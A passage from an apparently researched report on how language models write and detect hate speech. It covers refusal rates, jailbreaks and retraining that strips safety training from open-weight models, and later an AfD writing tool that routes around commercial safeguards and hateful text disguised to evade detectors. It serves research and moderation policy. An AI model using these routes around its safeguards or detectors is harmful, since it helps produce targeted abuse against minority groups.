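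The cause of the fall is less clear. The replication used 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate the publication of Shen and colleagues' results, so safety training that OpenAI did after publication can't have caused the fall. Shen and colleagues give only the general names of the models, so they may have tested earlier versions. OpenAI may also have changed something outside the models, such as a filter.

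The jailbreaks were also old. Both came from an earlier collection of prompts that people had already used on chatbots, which gave OpenAI time to train against them. One still worked on GPT-3.5 and the other did not. The model's refusals rose by about 700, close to the 612 requests made with each jailbreak. Blocking a single well-known prompt could therefore explain most of the change, and would not have made GPT-3.5 much safer against new jailbreaks.

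The zeros also don't rule out a low true rate. If an event never happens in n independent tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 1,836 tries, that is 0.16%, or about one text in 600. This limit applies only to these six prompts and two jailbreaks. A person who writes a new jailbreak, or leads up to the request over a long conversation, might succeed much more often.

The nine models also don't represent what people use in late 2026, since most are several years old and none are from Anthropic or Google. The replication shows that some developers have made their models refuse simple requests for hate almost every time, but it can't show how common this is across the industry.

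### How safety training produces refusals

The differences in the table mostly reflect safety training. Developers write a policy on what the model may say. People or other models then score its answers to many harmful and harmless requests against that policy, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

In a common form of this training, a simple formula describes the ideal result. Suppose the model can answer a request either with hate or with a refusal. Then

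new odds of hate = old odds × e^(−Δ/β)

Here Δ is how much higher the refusal scores than the hateful answer, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If hate and refusal were equally likely before training and Δ/β is 7, the chance of hate falls from one in two to about one in 1,100. A larger Δ lowers the chance further, but never to zero.

The formula also helps explain jailbreaks. A model learns the difference in score from the requests in its training, and may not apply it to a request that looks very different. In 2023, ChatGPT had apparently learned to refuse to write hate much better in its usual role than in the role of a bad person.

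Developers try to close these gaps by training on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on jailbreaks written by other models, called attackers. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added.) Because a model could do well against such attacks just by learning the attackers' habits, OpenAI took half the jailbreaks in one set of tests from an attacker not used in training. It reports high refusal rates and says that GPT-6 Astra withstands jailbreaks much better than the previous model. Those tests covered biological weapons, violence and cyberattacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about hate.

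OpenAI also trains its newer models to reason before they answer. According to the same card, this helps them follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to bypass those policies. A jailbreak may make a request look unlike anything in training, but a model that first works out what the user is asking for has a better chance of recognising the request.

A model that refuses everything containing abusive words would fail people with legitimate requests. A moderator may need a slur explained, a historian may want a summary of a propaganda leaflet, and a victim may want a threatening message translated. Developers therefore also penalise unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

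### What developers report about hate

System cards cover newer models than HateBench does, but their scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's main measure is the share of answers that do not break its policies, so 1.00 is a perfect score. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing its older test set because its models did so well on it that the scores no longer showed much progress. The new set is harder and has longer conversations in several languages, and language models grade the answers.

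Because the newer tests focus on cases that earlier models handled badly, a score of 0.90 does not mean that one answer in ten is unsafe in ordinary use. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported scores on hate between 0.965 and 1.000 for the models it compared. It also tests spoken requests, because a model may respond less safely to speech than to typed text. On these tests, OpenAI reported that the hate score rose from 0.87 for its older voice model to 1.00 for GPT-Live-1, and from 0.82 to 0.98 for the smaller versions. When requests included images, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower on hate than GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the GPT-5.6 family, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

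Some responses that tests count as failures may not be failures. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI attributes a hate score of 0.868 to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations, but the test had counted them as violations. A few such cases can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also merged its separate tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped. The card warns against comparing scores from different cards, since the prompts, policies and grading change. The scores therefore don't form a trend, though the recent ones are consistent with the replication's finding that newer OpenAI models rarely write hate.

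The same card estimates how often violations would occur in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 86,000 violations.

The forecast is more informative about ordinary use than a score on difficult prompts. But most people in the sample were not trying to produce abuse, so it is weak evidence of what a determined person could get. OpenAI also left out anyone who had not agreed to let it use their conversations to improve its models, and a person planning a hate campaign might well have opted out. On the other hand, the forecast ignores filters outside the model, which would stop some violations.

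Anthropic's published summaries cover harmful requests of many kinds, so they are weak evidence about hate in particular. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model usually gave harmless answers to single harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model behaved similarly to earlier models on requests related to the company's usage policy.

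The Opus 5 card reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives standing safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. Anyone generating thousands of messages would probably use the programming interface, where these instructions are absent unless the customer adds them.

### What refusals cost someone who wants hate

A person planning a hate campaign needs only one model that complies. Even a model that usually refuses can be useful if attempts are cheap. At Musser's prices of one cent for a generated post and 44 cents for a handwritten one, if a share p of attempts succeed, each hateful text costs 1/p cents, which is less than 44 cents as long as p is above about 2.3%. This assumes that software can sort the hateful texts from the refusals, so that nobody has to read them all.

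Plain requests to the six original HateBench models succeeded 9% of the time, at a cost of about 11 cents per hateful text. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and the replication's mix of plain and jailbroken requests, the cost is about 1.5 cents. No requests to GPT-4 succeeded, and even the highest success rate consistent with that result would make each text cost at least $6, far more than writing it by hand. Safety training can thus make a particular model useless for this purpose, at least with known prompts, but people can still choose another model.

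This supports the first point of the argument from easy writing, that people who know which model to choose can get usable hate on request. People who think attention limits the spread of toxic text can accept this without changing their view. The evidence is less useful for judging the danger of harassment, because HateBench tested requests for remarks about whole groups. How often a model insults a religion when asked does not show how often it would write 50 threatening messages to one woman, each mentioning something about her life.

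## What still gets written: open models, purpose-built tools and hostility within the rules

Users refused by the leading hosted models can still get hostile text in other ways. They can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. An organisation with some money can build its own writing tool on top of commercial models. Users can also ask a model to phrase hostility as a reasonable-sounding argument, which it may write even if it refuses to write slurs.

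### Training the refusals away

Safety training makes a model less likely to write hateful text, but anyone who has the model's weights can make it more likely again by training it on examples of answers that comply with hateful requests. The model still has the vocabulary and stereotypes it learned in pre-training, so the new training only has to change whether it answers.

Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a* *Closet Antisemite?*, looked for what remains underneath the refusals. They took 1,000 hostile statements about groups, blanked out the group's name, and calculated how strongly the descriptive words pushed a model towards each possible name. The model did not have to write anything, so it had no chance to refuse. For n groups, a model with no bias would give each one a share of 1/n. The researchers measured the distance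 from that even split as

bias = Σ B(g) × log(B(g) / (1/n))

where B(g) is the average share for group g. The score is zero for an even split and log n if one group gets everything.

Researchers tested five open-weight models: Mistral 7B, two generations of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemma. Only Mistral wrote toxic text when asked to make a sentence steadily worse, but scores differed between groups in all five models. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of them. Llama 3 was the least biased, while the second Gemma was more biased against Jews and Muslims than the first.

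A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is hostile to Jews. It may only have learned that antisemites accuse them of greed, which a good moderator also needs to know. But someone who wants to retrain the model can use the association whether it reflects prejudice or knowledge.

Retraining can make a model produce hateful text even without hateful examples. The Jerusalem Post reports that the firm AE Studio retrained OpenAI's GPT-4 on insecure computer code that contained no hate speech, then asked it neutral questions about its vision for different groups. The model gave hateful answers, most often about Jews. GPT-4 is a hosted model, so this weakness is not limited to open-weight models, though OpenAI can close the account of a customer who exploits it.

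Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They report that the gap widened as the models got larger, because larger models have more dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to hold back.

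Hate probably follows a different pattern, because a small model can already write insults and removing the refusals from a huge one adds little. Model size may matter more for messages that mention details of a person's life, or for arguments that have to sound sensible.

Developers also can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. If Meta releases a safer Llama, the old version still works for anyone who kept it. Meta can't see how many people have retrained their copies.

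Even so, most researchers in the area are not persuaded that developers should stop releasing weights. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, a tool that simulates attempts to remove safety features. Rambhatla, who directs the university's Critical Machine Learning Lab, expects the consequences to grow as open-weight models improve, but also calls these models essential to research and accountability. The audit of hidden bias, for example, depended on access to the models' internal calculations.

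### Open-weight models as their developers released them

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, a test of 17 open-weight models. The researchers wrote ten prompts about antisemitic tropes, Holocaust denial, weapons and similar subjects, and gave each prompt to each model ten times, which produced 1,700 responses. They did not retrain any of the models, so the results are about the safeguards that came with them.

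Software searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals, for phrases such as "for educational purposes only" that the ADL counted as evasion, and for harmful words. The ADL then combined the three rates into a "guardrail score":

score = W_R × refusal + W_E × (1 − evasion) + (1 − W_R − W_E) × (1 − harm)

The weights W_R and W_E varied by prompt, and refusals counted for more where the researchers thought a model should always refuse. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest in the main comparison, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. The ADL left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b out of most results because it refused nearly everything and scored 99.

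The ADL also tested two closed, hosted OpenAI models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below the open model Phi-4. The ADL suggested that GPT-5 scored lower because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would refuse.

The formula gives that approach a lower score than refusing. A model that never refuses, never evades and never writes anything harmful scores only 1 − W_R. If refusals have half the weight, a model that explains why a conspiracy theory is false every time scores 50, while a model that refuses every time scores 100. The harm rate is also problematic because the list of harmful words included "racist" and "discriminate", which are hard to avoid when explaining what is wrong with a stereotype. The ADL also had people review responses, but acknowledged that some labels could be wrong and called the study exploratory.

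The results for single prompts are easier to interpret. The models produced harmful content in 14% of responses to a request for Holocaust denial, and no open-weight model refused a prompt built on an old trope about a global Jewish conspiracy. When researchers asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, 44% of responses were harmful by the ADL's measure, though most of the addresses were wrong. Such requests matter most to people concerned about threats to particular targets, since a message with the correct address can frighten a congregation even if nobody else reads it.

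JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) questioned the ADL's claim that the models were easy to manipulate, because some of the prompts were long and elaborate. This objection is fair for ordinary users, who are unlikely to invent an emergency to get an answer. It matters less for a campaign, where someone writes the prompt once and software sends it thousands of times. Some of the models were also old, but the ADL told Jewish Insider (2025) in response that people can still download and modify them.

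In *All You Need Is S P A C E*, Dutta, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) jailbroke Llama 3 and asked it to make a hostile sentence about each of 20 groups more toxic, 1,000 times per group. They repeated the test without the jailbreak on Llama 3 and, for comparison, on Llama 2.

| Share of responses | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with jailbreak | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 55.8% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
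| Calling for or describing violence against a group | 13.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Containing words such as "should" or "must" | 10.8% | 20.7% | 10.0% |

The jailbreak raised the number of violent responses from roughly 2,640 to 3,450. The words "should" and "must" also became more common, and many of the sentences containing them were about what ought to happen to the group, which is closer to incitement than to insult.

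The first row is harder to trust. Llama 2 had resisted a very similar request in the 2024 experiments on PaLM 2, but here nearly nine in ten of its responses were offensive. The paper, a two-page student abstract, does not explain the difference. It also describes the offensive share once as all offensive responses and once as only those that mention violence. The request itself contained an insulting sentence, so a model that only repeated it might have counted as offensive. The violence figures are better evidence. Even without a jailbreak, Llama 3 wrote violent text about one time in eight.

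### Tools for a particular kind of user

Some organisations have designed products to produce hostile text. According to The Jerusalem Post, the social network Gab runs several chatbots that promote conspiracy theories about Jews, including one that plays Adolf Hitler and denies the Holocaust. Users do not need to jailbreak or retrain such a bot, because the operator has already designed it to write this kind of text.

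A more revealing case is Alternita, a writing tool for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), because it runs on models from companies that train them to refuse requests for hateful text. In July 2026 the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV reported in *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD* ("The AfD's propaganda AI") that a company belonging to the party's national executive had built the tool on technology from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It produces posts, slogans and graphics in the party's design. The channels of Alice Weidel, the party's co-leader, were already connected to it, and the AfD planned to present it at its convention in Erfurt that weekend. Weidel declared at the convention that the party was ready to govern, after strong gains in the polls (DW, *Far-right AfD reaffirms ambition to govern Germany*, 2026).

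The platform is registered in the name of Hans-Holger Malcomeß, the AfD's general secretary, according to The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026). It offers users posts "in five minutes, with your positions, in your style, your branding". A member can give it a news article and get back provocative posts after a few clicks.

CORRECTIV's journalists posed as party members to test the tool, and Ellerton (2026) summarizes the results in *Investigation*, written for the LGBTQ news site TheColu.mn. One post warned of a "rainbow dictatorship", and the tool added an AI-generated picture of a burning rainbow flag. When the journalists uploaded articles about migration and asked for sharper wording, the posts became more provocative and demanded "immediate and comprehensive remigration" and a "citizenship moratorium". The journalists also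 uploaded material from a neo-Nazi publication, and the tool turned it into new posts without blocking it or showing an error.

The problem is that the tool turned the neo-Nazi text into campaign posts. Accepting the text is not a failure in itself, since a historian or a moderator might have a good reason to upload it. How serious the problem is depends on how much of the original hostility survived in the posts.

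Ellerton concludes that building a commercial model into another company's platform can get around the model's safeguards. This is plausible because the platform's operator writes the model's standing instructions, and the 2023 persona tests on ChatGPT showed how far such instructions can weaken refusals. But the models in Ellerton's tests may simply treat a post against immigration as ordinary politics and write it for anyone. Checking this would require sending the same articles and requests directly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

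Any of the three companies could stop serving Alternita, but one alone would achieve little, because the tool could use the other two. If all three stopped, its builders could switch to an open-weight model, perhaps with worse German or clumsier graphics. Cutting off access would make more work for the party and somewhat lower the quality of the tool's output, but it probably wouldn't end the project.

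Markus Beckedahl, who directs the Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy, warned in comments to CORRECTIV that the tool could control a bot army posting once a second. That would be 86,400 posts a day. In the undercover tests, however, people requested posts and received drafts. The connection to Weidel's channels may matter more, because a party leader already has an audience and does not need thousands of fake accounts to find one.

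Other parties could build tools like Alternita. Stephanie Geise, a professor at the University of Bremen, argues in ZeMKI's *Rechte KI-generierte Inhalte in Politik und Wahlkampf* (2026) that far-right parties have fewer qualms about using every means of communication, even ethically questionable ones. If she is right, such tools will spread unevenly among parties, and the models' refusals will matter less than the restraint of the people who use them.

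### Hostility in the form of an argument

The posts from Alternita contain few words that a filter would look for. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls such text "soft hate". Soft hate appeals to shared values such as safety or tradition and leads the reader to conclude that a group should lose rights or be kept out. The paper distinguishes it from "hard hate", which includes slurs and threats but also ironic or coded insults.

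To measure how well detectors catch hostility without abusive language, the researchers gathered about 266,000 posts and comments from existing research collections and kept 16,426 clearly hateful ones. A language model identified the position behind each post and wrote an argument for it without abusive language. The researchers selected 4,745 of these arguments, covering 28 groups, and had the model write two subtler versions of each, one that only hints at which group it means and one that reads like a casual social media post, with disclaimers and insinuations.

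Refusals protected weakly against this in DeepSeek-V3.1, the model they used. It refused 89% of direct requests to write hate about a group, 44% of requests to rewrite hateful posts more softly, and none of the requests that used the researchers' own procedure for building arguments.

They then ran 12 detectors on all four versions. The table shows the share of texts that each of five detectors flagged as hateful, and the average across all 12. The last row shows the share of a 500-case sample in which at least two of three trained readers could infer a hostile position.

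| | Original post | Argument | Group only hinted at | Casual post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini (OpenAI) | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma3-4B (Google) | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (Alibaba) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B (Meta) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of 12 detectors | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
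| Human readers | – | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |

Human readers found no hostile position in 36% of the casual posts, which leaves 64% for the detectors to catch. The detectors flagged 21.2% on average, so even if every flagged post was among that 64%, they caught about a third of what readers recognised (21.2 ÷ 64). For the plain arguments, the same calculation gives about half.

The drop from the first column also comes partly from how Su and colleagues chose the texts. They kept an original post only if at least eight of 11 detectors had flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the 12 they tested later, which raised the scores in the first column. For the arguments, they used two other detectors to remove anything that looked openly hateful, which lowered the scores in the remaining columns. A random sample of real posts would probably show a smaller gap. The style of the generated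 texts is realistic, though. Readers who saw 155 of them mixed with 155 real ones from X could tell the two apart only 57% of the time.

Another experiment suggests why detectors miss these texts. Researchers gave three language models the unstated claim that links each argument's facts to its conclusion, and Qwen3-4B's detection rate on the casual posts rose from 23% to 92%. The researchers take this to mean that the models can recognise hate but fail to work out what a text implies. But the unstated claim is often plainly hostile to the group, so adding it also makes the text much easier to flag.

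The main test contained no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A smaller test paired hostile arguments with similar arguments for welcoming or protecting the same groups. GPT5-mini labelled 73% of these texts correctly, compared with 95% on an older test of hate detection. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS labelled 55% correctly, not much better than guessing if the two kinds were equally common. So besides being too lenient, the detectors often can't tell an argument against a group from an argument for it.

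### Where provocation ends and hate speech begins

One example in SoftHateBench starts from a post about setting fire to a Muslim woman's headscarf. The soft version is a claim that public institutions often ban clothing they think promotes a religion, and that schools and government bodies in several secular countries have rejected headscarves. The original post is hate speech by almost any definition, but a member of parliament could include the soft version in a speech about school uniforms.

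Su and colleagues would count both as hate because both come from the same hostile position. There is a good case for this, since a campaign that replaces its slurs with arguments still has the same aim, and polite wording may help it reach people who would be put off by abuse. If platforms judge only the words, they teach hate groups which words to avoid. Language models make this easy, since anyone can now use one to turn a crude post into a respectable one.

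The case against a rule banning implied conclusions is that readers and platforms see only the text. The same sentences could come from an author who hates Muslims or from one who believes in secular schools, so moderators would have to guess at motives. The rule would also most affect the subjects that elections are about. The detectors did worst on politics and social class, where Su and colleagues found that hostility often resembles legitimate debate. GPT5-mini flagged only 20% of the arguments against "elites", one of their 28 groups, compared with 85% of those against gay men and lesbians. Many people would call that good judgement, because attacking the powerful is an ordinary part of politics.

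The UN's definition helps with some cases. It covers a post calling gay people a danger to children, but not a post opposing a law that protects gay couples. A demand for a "citizenship moratorium" also falls outside it, because that is a position on a law. "Remigration" is harder to place. It can mean deporting people who have no right to stay, which is lawful in most countries, or expelling citizens because of their ancestry, which would target them for who they are. When a post uses the word without explanation, each reader can choose either meaning.

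In a motion to the German parliament in April 2026, before the Alternita story, AfD leaders Weidel and Chrupalla (2026) demanded an end to federal funding for CORRECTIV, citing a Berlin court's ruling against it over its claim that a meeting in Potsdam had involved a "master plan" to expel German citizens. The ruling doesn't bear on the Alternita tests, but it shows how much can depend on whether a plan includes citizens. It is also a reason to prefer the tool's actual output to either side's description of it. CORRECTIV calls that output incitement, but the milder term "rage bait" fits the published examples better.

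Like the tests of refusals, the evidence on these routes supports the argument that language models make toxic text easy to produce. It is weaker support for the claim that models have greatly increased the amount of such text, because political parties and newspapers were producing polite arguments against minorities long before anyone automated them. Models add the ability to rewrite openly hateful material in that style within minutes, so the performance of detectors matters more than it did when most online hate contained slurs.

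## Whether automatic detectors catch machine-written hate

The arguments in SoftHateBench contained no abusive words, and detectors missed more than half of them. Much online hate is cruder. When language models write crude hate on request, the better detectors catch more than 80% of it, but they also flag so many harmless texts that a platform can't just delete whatever they flag.

### From a score to a decision

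Developers build most detectors from labelled examples. People mark thousands of posts as hateful or not, and developers train a program until its scores match those labels. The program then scores new posts, and the operator sets the score above which a post is treated as hateful. Many newer detectors are general-purpose language models. The operator gives the model a written policy and a post and asks whether the post violates the policy, so the operator can change the rules by editing the prompt instead of collecting new training data.

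The choice of threshold can change whether a text is flagged. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, worked out from the results of seven systems that OpenAI's moderation service flags texts scoring above about 0.40, while Mistral's flags those above 0.629. If a text scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's service would flag it as hate speech. Some detectors are also more sensitive to the threshold than others. When Becker and colleagues tried many thresholds on the HateBench texts, the F1 scores of Perspective and of OpenAI's current detector, omni-Moderation, dropped steeply on either side of the best value, while those of four other detectors stayed about the same over a wide range.

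A mistake has different costs in each of the jobs that detectors do:

- **Cleaning training data.** Google has used Perspective to remove toxic pages before training. Perspective flags African-American English and posts by gay and transgender people too often, so Hartmann and colleagues argue that this filtering leaves models worse at understanding those communities.
- **Checking what a model writes.** OpenAI used its own detector to measure how often GPT-4 wrote toxic text before releasing it. A false alarm in a live product blocks a legitimate answer.
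- **Moderating posts.** A false alarm either removes someone's lawful speech or takes up a moderator's time.

Since users of open-weight models can switch off checks on the answers, the detector that matters for a hate campaign is usually the platform's.

### Eight detectors and 7,838 machine-written texts

HateBench was the first large test of whether detectors trained on human posts also work on machine-written ones. Shen and colleagues removed the refusals from their 11,016 labelled texts, which left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless ones. They ran eight detectors on these texts and, for comparison, on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Four of the detectors were well known, including Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, and the other four were popular free ones whose definitions of hate matched the UN's.

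In 2026 Becker and colleagues repeated the test on the same machine-written texts and added omni-Moderation. The table gives the F1 scores from both years.

| Detector | Machine-written, 2025 | Machine-written, 2026 | Human-written, 2025 | Human-written, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.742 | 0.663 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.632 | – |
| omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | – | 0.838 | – | 0.520 |
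| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.549 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.679 | 0.484 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| Detoxify, original | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.558 | 0.472 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 0.730 | 0.811 | 0.543 | 0.593 |

The overall scores on machine-written text are similar in both years, and some of the small differences come from how the scores were calculated. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 score for hateful texts with the F1 score for harmless ones, while most of the 2026 figures match the usual formula for hateful texts alone. By that formula, TweetHate's 2025 score would be 0.848, almost the same as the 0.844 in the replication.

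Becker and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the test texts. A platform can't do that because it doesn't know in advance which posts are hateful, so it should expect somewhat lower scores.

### Why scores fell on GPT-4's texts

Within the overall scores, results varied widely depending on which model wrote the text. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4. For OpenAI's Moderation, F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Shen and colleagues concluded that detectors need constant updating because they become less effective on text from newer models.

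They offer two reasons. First, GPT-4's prose was harder to read and less predictable than GPT-3.5's, with a more varied vocabulary. A standard readability formula put its texts at about a twelfth-grade level in American schools, compared with tenth grade for GPT-3.5. Second, GPT-4's harmless texts contained more swearing. Profanity, often used to emphasise a compliment, appeared in 53% of them and in 17% of GPT-3.5's.

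The swearing explanation fits the numbers better. Perspective judged 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's, so it missed a smaller share of GPT-4's hate. The F1 score was lower for GPT-4 because Perspective flagged more than half of its harmless texts. These false alarms also carried more weight because hateful texts made up only 31% of GPT-4's output, compared with 72% of GPT-3.5's.

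This makes the result less worrying for anyone who fears that better models will write hate that filters can't detect, but it also means that filters may wrongly flag people who swear affectionately. The replication doesn't show whether hate from the newest models is harder to detect, because GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b wrote none.

### Machine-written and human-written hate

Every detector in the table scored lower on human comments than on machine-written texts, often by a wide margin. When Shen and colleagues mapped samples of both by their features, the human comments were more scattered. People misspell words, use local slang and refer to things that only other readers of the thread would understand.

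Language models also seem to have a limited range of insults. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to make neutral sentences toxic, then trained programs on the results to rewrite toxic text politely. These programs did up to 30% worse than ones trained on human toxic text, and the researchers traced the problem to the models' small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. A detector that recognizes the common insults would catch much of such text.

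The comparison between human-written and machine-written hate still isn't fair, because the two collections differ in length and subject, and different people labelled them. The HateBench texts also come from six short prompts, none of which asked for anything that would pass as an ordinary comment. Someone planning a campaign could give a model real posts to imitate, and the readers in SoftHateBench could hardly tell such imitations from posts on X. The results show only that detectors can recognise the hateful text a model writes by default, not machine-written hate in general.

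Words that name groups cause detection errors in both human-written and machine-written text. Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time to see which changed the scores most, and for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate it was "gay". In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including a cheerful post by someone glad to be gay. These texts were evidently human comments, since the machine-written collections contain fewer than 500 texts about any one group. Becker and colleagues attribute the errors to their choice of threshold, because the problem disappeared when they went back to the original results. A threshold that gives the best overall score can therefore work very badly for one group.

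The tests described so far used texts that nobody had tried to disguise. When Shen and colleagues altered hateful texts to avoid detection, the texts evaded all three targeted detectors most of the time. Becker and colleagues found omni-Moderation only slightly more robust than its predecessor.

### How rarity produces false alarms

Hate is much rarer on real platforms than in HateBench, which lowers a detector's precision. On the HateBench texts, omni-Moderation had a recall of 0.854 and a precision of 0.823. It therefore caught about 3,109 of the 3,641 hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 669 of the 4,197 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on a million posts, of which 1% were hateful:

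| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hateful posts | 8,540 | 1,460 |
| 990,000 harmless posts | about 158,000 | about 832,000 |

Only 8,540 of roughly 166,000 flagged posts would be hateful, so precision would drop from 82% to about 5%.

The harmless texts in HateBench all discuss religions, ethnicities and other groups and often contain swearing, so they are harder to judge than ordinary posts. The example therefore shows the effect of rarity but is not a forecast of how omni-Moderation would do on a real platform.

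Measurements on real posts show the same problem. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. They scored detectors by average precision, which is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more hate. The average score was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, 40% on the datasets researchers usually use, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

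The rarity of hate was only one cause of false alarms. Tweets that were rude without attacking anyone's identity were several times as common as hate, and detectors gave many of them very high scores. Other false alarms came from people quoting hate speech to object to it.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a far stronger model than any in the earlier test. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. No detector achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold.

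Detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones. A moderator who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets she read, compared with one in every 345 if she read at random. A detector can therefore save moderators most of the searching, even when it is too unreliable to remove posts by itself. The amount of hate a platform catches then depends on how many moderators it employs.

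### Language models as moderators

General-purpose language models can now match purpose-built detectors without special training. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the original HateBench texts, and it reached an F1 of 0.865 on hate, about as high as TweetHate's. It caught 92% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines toxic posts about AI, compares several detectors on 766 human-labelled posts, 14.6% of them toxic. GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

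These samples contain far more abuse than a normal feed. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They had people apply Bluesky's policy to 1,000 random posts, then gave several models the same policy. The people judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe.

| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
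| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts but missed almost nine in ten unsafe ones. The models caught roughly two-thirds of the unsafe posts, but about half of the posts they flagged were safe. Calculated from these figures, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged was about 1.5% for Gemini 3.5 and about 3.6% for GPT-5.6. Both rates are far below omni-Moderation's 16% on HateBench, which is further evidence that ordinary posts are easier to classify.

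The test is weaker evidence about detecting hate than it seems. "Unsafe" also covered pornography, gore and self-harm, and many posts had images. Bluesky automates labels for those categories and leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators. Only about 27 posts were unsafe, so judging two or three of them differently would change a model's recall by around ten percentage points.

The models flagged far too many posts when the policy gave only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically to recognise unsafe content, reached an F1 of only 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

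Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to detection for a small platform. Running Gemini 3.5 on the benchmark's 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or about one cent per post. Musser estimated about the same cost for writing a post with a model. A network with hundreds of millions of posts a day could not afford to check every post this way, but it could use a cheap detector to select the suspicious posts and send only those to an expensive model.

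### Disagreement between detectors

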